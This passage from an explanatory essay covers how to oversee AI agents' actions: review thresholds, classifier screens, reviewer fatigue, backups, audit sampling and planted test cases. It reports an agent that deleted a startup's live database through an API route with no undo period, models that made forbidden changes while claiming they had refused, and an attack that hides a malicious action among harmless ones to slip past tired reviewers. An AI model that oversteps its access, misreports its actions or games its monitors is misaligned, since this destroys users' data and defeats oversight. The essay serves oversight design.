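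Turan simulated this effect with a reviewer who is perfect for the first 25 reviews and then loses two percentage points of accuracy with each further review, down to a floor of 20%. When this reviewer received every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when the reviewer received only the riskiest 64% of actions. The 64% figure is not a guide for real use, because two-thirds of the test actions were dangerous, and the result follows from the assumed fatigue. If the guard sends most routine actions to a person, an attacker can also place a malicious action after 50 harmless ones, when the reviewer is tired. In the simulation, this worked 40% of the time against a guard that sent 88% of routine actions for review, and never against one that sent 26%.

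A guard can also account for a reviewer's fatigue when choosing which cases to pass to them. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) describes a system that estimates how workload has changed a person's accuracy before giving them another case. The system did better than competing methods under a fatigue pattern taken from human studies, although its main tests involved labelling pictures.

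### A two-stage screen on 10,000 actions

Suppose 10,000 actions reach auto mode's classifier and ten of them are dangerous. We have to assume the ten, since nobody has measured the real number. At Anthropic's published error rates, the fast filter alone would block about 850 harmless actions and miss about one dangerous one. Both stages together would block about 40 harmless actions and about eight dangerous ones, and miss about two, so about one in six blocked actions would be dangerous.

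The second stage releases about 810 harmless actions and, on average, one additional dangerous action. It is therefore worth having if a typical dangerous action does less damage than about 780 needless blocks. If each needless block delays the agent by a minute while it finds another way, the break-even point is about 13 hours of lost work. Many overreaching actions would take less time than that to repair, but a lost production database could take far more.

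These figures depend heavily on the assumed number of dangerous actions. If only one of the 10,000 actions were dangerous, about one block in 50 would be correct, and the break-even damage would be ten times higher. If 100 were dangerous, about two blocks in three would be correct. A company that moves its agents from writing websites to running servers could therefore need a stricter line even if the classifier's error rates stayed the same.

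Adding rules to a screen also moves the line, because any one rule can hold up an action. Suppose a screen has 23 rules and each wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions. The screen holds up about 21% of harmless actions if the rules' mistakes are independent, but only 1% if the rules all make the same mistakes. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026), which tests 23 rules, therefore counts each needlessly interrupted action once instead of averaging over the rules, and counts a dangerous action as missed only if no rule flags it.

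### When reviewers can check only so many

Many teams can't review every action that meets the rule. If a team has time for 50 careful reviews a day, it should rank the actions by *p* × *H* and review the top 50, which sets the line at the fiftieth action's value.

| Action | Chance of harm | Cost of harm | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the live database | 0.1% | $500,000 | $500 |
| Publish a report | 1% | $10,000 | $100 |
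| Delete test files | 10% | $50 | $5 |

Ranking these actions by the chance of harm alone would put them in exactly the opposite order.

Ranking by *p* × *H* assumes that every review takes the same effort and works equally well. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) instead rank by risk × fixability × impact ÷ cost. They tested this on 720 AI-written answers, half of them wrong, with time to check 144. Ranking by risk alone found almost as many wrong answers as their method did, but only about 43 of them could be corrected from the available evidence, compared with about 102 under their method. The researchers assigned fixability by type of error and didn't measure it with real reviewers. A reviewer can stop nearly any harmful agent action by refusing it, so for agents, fixability matters less than whether the reviewer can recognise the harm. Spending ten minutes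 on a readable database change may therefore prevent more damage than spending the same time on a script that nobody in the team understands.

Software can improve the ranking by looking at what the agent has already done. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs under different approval rules. A rule based on whether an action reads or writes would have prompted a person at 18 of 29 identifiable attack actions. A second rule also treated requests to outside addresses as risky once the agent had read data, and would have prompted at all 29. Across 1,209 harmless runs, it raised the number of prompts from 1,895 to 1,904. All of the improvement came from treating web visits as possible leaks, so it may not extend to other kinds of attack.

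An agent can also save a reviewer's time by finding missing facts itself. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) works out when an agent that lacks information should stop searching and ask a person. Another search is worthwhile if its cost is less than its chance of success multiplied by the cost of asking and waiting. After enough failed searches, the agent should ask. If the cost of asking is low, it should ask at once and keep searching while it waits.

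If a company doubles its agents but keeps the same number of reviewers, the share of actions under review halves, and the line for review rises without anyone deciding that it should. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, recommend setting a maximum load per reviewer for each level of risk. When the queue exceeds that load, the company should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

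The basic rule can also recommend too little review, because it treats each action separately. An agent may build on its own earlier mistakes, so unreviewed actions become more dangerous as their share grows. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this with a share *a* of actions that run without review, an expected harm *h* from each and a factor *β* for how fast errors spread. The average cost per action is

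(1 − *a*)*c* + *ah*(1 + *βa*),

which is lowest at *a* = (*c* − *h*) / (2*βh*), provided that value lies between 0 and 1. If *h* is a third of the review cost, the basic rule would recommend no review at all. With *β* at about 1.3, this model recommends reviewing roughly a fifth of the actions. It assumes that reviewers catch everything, so it overstates what those reviews would achieve.

### Rare disasters

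Multiplying *p* by *H* works badly when *p* is tiny and *H* is enormous. Suppose an action could cost a company $100 million and the classifier puts the chance at one in ten million. The expected harm is $10, which might not justify a careful review. If the true chance is one in 100,000, the expected harm is $1,000. No practical test could distinguish those two probabilities, and a classifier's score is even less likely to do so.

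An average is also a poor guide to a loss that would end the company, since a bankrupt firm can't make the money back on later actions. It therefore makes sense to require review for a few actions whatever their score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives such a rule. The agent consults a person when its chance of success is too low, the cost is over a spending limit or the action is irreversible, and a high confidence score doesn't cancel the other two conditions. Anthropic's hard denies for data leaks are stricter, since even the user's request can't lift them.

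Such lists tend to grow too long. Waghmare and Sufi's draft register puts 115 of 536 agent tools, or 21%, in its least reversible class, and sending any email arguably belongs there. Asking people to approve every use of these tools would bring back approval fatigue. The list should therefore include only actions that are both hard to undo and able to do very large damage, such as deleting a live database and its backups.

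Raising the formula's *H* for a whole class of actions doesn't avoid this problem. Turan weighted a missed action of the worst kind 50 times as heavily as a false alarm, and the guard's best setting under that weighting sent almost everything to a person. A short fixed list limits that caution to the actions that need it.

### Making the harm smaller

A company can often make a dangerous action safer instead of reviewing it. Suppose deleting a database by mistake would cost $500,000, and a careful review costs $15 and catches 90% of mistakes. The review is worthwhile if the chance of a mistake is above 1 in 30,000. If the company can restore the database within minutes, so that a mistake costs only $500, the threshold rises to 1 in 30. The deletion can then go in a lower review tier, much as a building project can when the developer promises a safeguard.

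A backup or a sandbox lowers *H* directly. In a dry run, a command lists what it would do without doing it. This leaves the harm of a real mistake unchanged but makes one less likely, because somebody can see if the list includes the wrong files.

The PocketOS deletion showed that a lower tier is only as safe as the safeguard used to justify it. The hosting company, Railway, gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion made from its dashboard. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* reports that the agent instead sent its command through Railway's programming interface, where deletions took effect immediately. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports Crane's complaint that the backups were on the same storage volume as the live data. Neither the undo period nor those backups would have justified moving deletions to a lower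 tier. Railway later recovered the data and now applies the 48-hour delay to deletions made by either route.

Somebody therefore has to test the safeguard on the route the agent will actually use. Waghmare and Sufi propose that, before each action, software should confirm that it has saved the earlier state, and that the action should return to its higher class if the confirmation fails. They also require that whoever is acting already has the authority to restore the earlier state, and that no outsider has seen or acted on the change. The last condition matters because restoring a backup can't undo the leak of a customer list.

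Restoring a backup can itself cause damage. In the researchers' tests, an agent edited a file, someone else added to it, and restoring the saved copy then erased that person's work. Merging the two versions kept additions in a separate paragraph but couldn't settle edits that overlapped. An undo period helps only if somebody notices the mistake before it ends. If an agent deletes the payroll records on a Friday evening, a 48-hour undo period may run out before anyone looks for them.

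### Looking for missed cases

Auditors have to check what each action did in a random sample of those that ran without review, because missed cases never appear among the blocked actions.

A clean sample puts a limit on how common harm can be. If a share *q* of the exempt actions is harmful, the chance that *n* random ones are all harmless is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*q*. So if auditors check *n* actions and find no harm, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about

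3 / *n*.

Auditors therefore need about 30,000 clean samples to show that fewer than one exempt action in 10,000 is harmful. If they find one harmful action, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n* and they need about 47,000 samples. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug safety researchers use the same "rule of 3" for side effects that no trial participant had. Even one in 10,000 may be too many, because a company whose agents take a million exempt actions a day could have 100 harmful ones daily.

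The formula holds only if the auditors recognise every harm they look at. If they catch only a share *r*, the limit becomes 3/(*rn*). An auditor as good as auto mode's classifier would need about 34,000 clean samples, and one as good as Anthropic's testers would need about 220,000. The samples should also come from many sessions, since one wrong guess by an agent can affect every action in a session.

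A model could audit 30,000 actions for $84 at the cost given in *LatentRiskBench*, while a person who spent five minutes on each would need 2,500 hours. But a model that makes the same mistakes as the classifier would approve the same harmful actions, so the auditor needs facts that the classifier lacked, above all a record of what changed. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) compared databases before and after agents worked on them. Models from one family had made a forbidden change while stating that they had refused, so an auditor who read only the transcript would have recorded those runs as safe.

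Khurdi's results also show why a single test before release isn't enough. In a main test of three models, no task caused damage on every run. In an earlier set, 13 combinations of model and task caused damage at least once, but a single run of one of them would have shown no damage 80% of the time. The most capable model did damage on one task, in five of its 32 runs. A tester would have to repeat that task about 18 times to have a 95% chance of seeing the damage at least once.

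### Sampling where the stakes are high

A purely random sample contains few of the actions that matter most. Suppose agents take ten million exempt actions and 1% of them touch live systems. A random sample of 30,000 would include about 300 that do. Even if reviewers found no harm in those 300, the true harm rate on live systems could still be as high as 1%.

The auditors could instead sample 15,000 actions from the live systems and 15,000 from everything else. If both samples are clean, the limit is one in 5,000 for each group. That is twice as loose as before for ordinary actions, but 50 times tighter for live systems. To estimate the overall rate, the auditors must weight the live systems' rate at 1% and the other rate at 99%, because live systems make up half the sample but only 1% of all actions.

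Within each group, auditors can also sample actions more often if a model scores them as risky. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) recommends combining grouping with this risk-based sampling, because simple random sampling gives very uncertain estimates when errors are rare, and grouping gives some protection if the risk scores are wrong. Every exempt action still needs some chance of selection, because auditors who never sample the actions with the lowest scores can't discover whether those scores are wrong.

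### Planted test cases

Random audits measure how much harm gets through, but they are a poor measure of an individual reviewer, who may see a dangerous action only once a year. Airports solve this by inserting pictures of guns, knives and bombs into X-ray images of real bags. Officers get immediate feedback, and under EU rules those who find too few planted items must retrain and pass a test before they return to screening. Planting also makes targets more common, which should help officers find the real ones.

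*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that officers at one European airport found 88% of the planted items. But officers from that airport judged 34% of the images unrealistic because, for example, a gun cut through a shoe or lay in plain view on top of a purse. The problem affected 65% of images with loose items in a tray but only 8% of those with bags. If officers learn to spot bad editing, their scores will overstate how well they find real weapons.

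Reid and colleagues recommend testing people who approve agents' actions in the same way. They suggest planting known errors and replays of near misses, then comparing what reviewers catch under their normal load with what they catch when they have plenty of time. The difference directly measures the effect of overload. As in Anthropic's experiment, the software must ensure that a planted command doesn't run if a reviewer approves it.

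Judging one reviewer takes many planted cases. A reviewer who catches 17 out of 20 has a measured rate of 85%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 62% to 97%. Planted cases also test only the dangers somebody thought of, so they can't replace the random audit.

### Checking again after a change

These measurements all describe one agent whose actions are checked by one screen. In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) worked out how much can be learned about a new setup from old records. If a company is considering a stricter screen that would end a session at the first risky action, it can replay its logs and see where each session would have stopped.

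The logs must record when harm happened. Suppose the new screen would have stopped a session at its third action. It would have prevented harm at the fourth action but not at the second. If the log records only that the session did harm, nobody can tell whether the screen would have prevented it. In the researchers' tests, leaving out this detail raised the highest rate of harm consistent with the evidence by up to 2.5 times.

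Most agent systems let the agent try again after a refusal, and old logs can't show what it would have tried after a new screen refused it. Zhao and colleagues could not decide from 7,200 recorded sessions whether to approve either of two new screens that allowed retries. They then restored the saved state of each session that a new screen would have interrupted and let the agent continue from there. This led to the same decisions as a full live test and took half as many calls to the agent.

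Loosening a screen is harder to check than tightening it, because the log doesn't show how the sessions stopped by the old screen would have continued. A new model causes a similar problem. The old records are still useful where the new model takes the same actions in the same situations, which the company can check by running it on the recorded inputs. Where it acts differently, the auditors have to start counting again, because the 30,000 clean samples came from a different agent.
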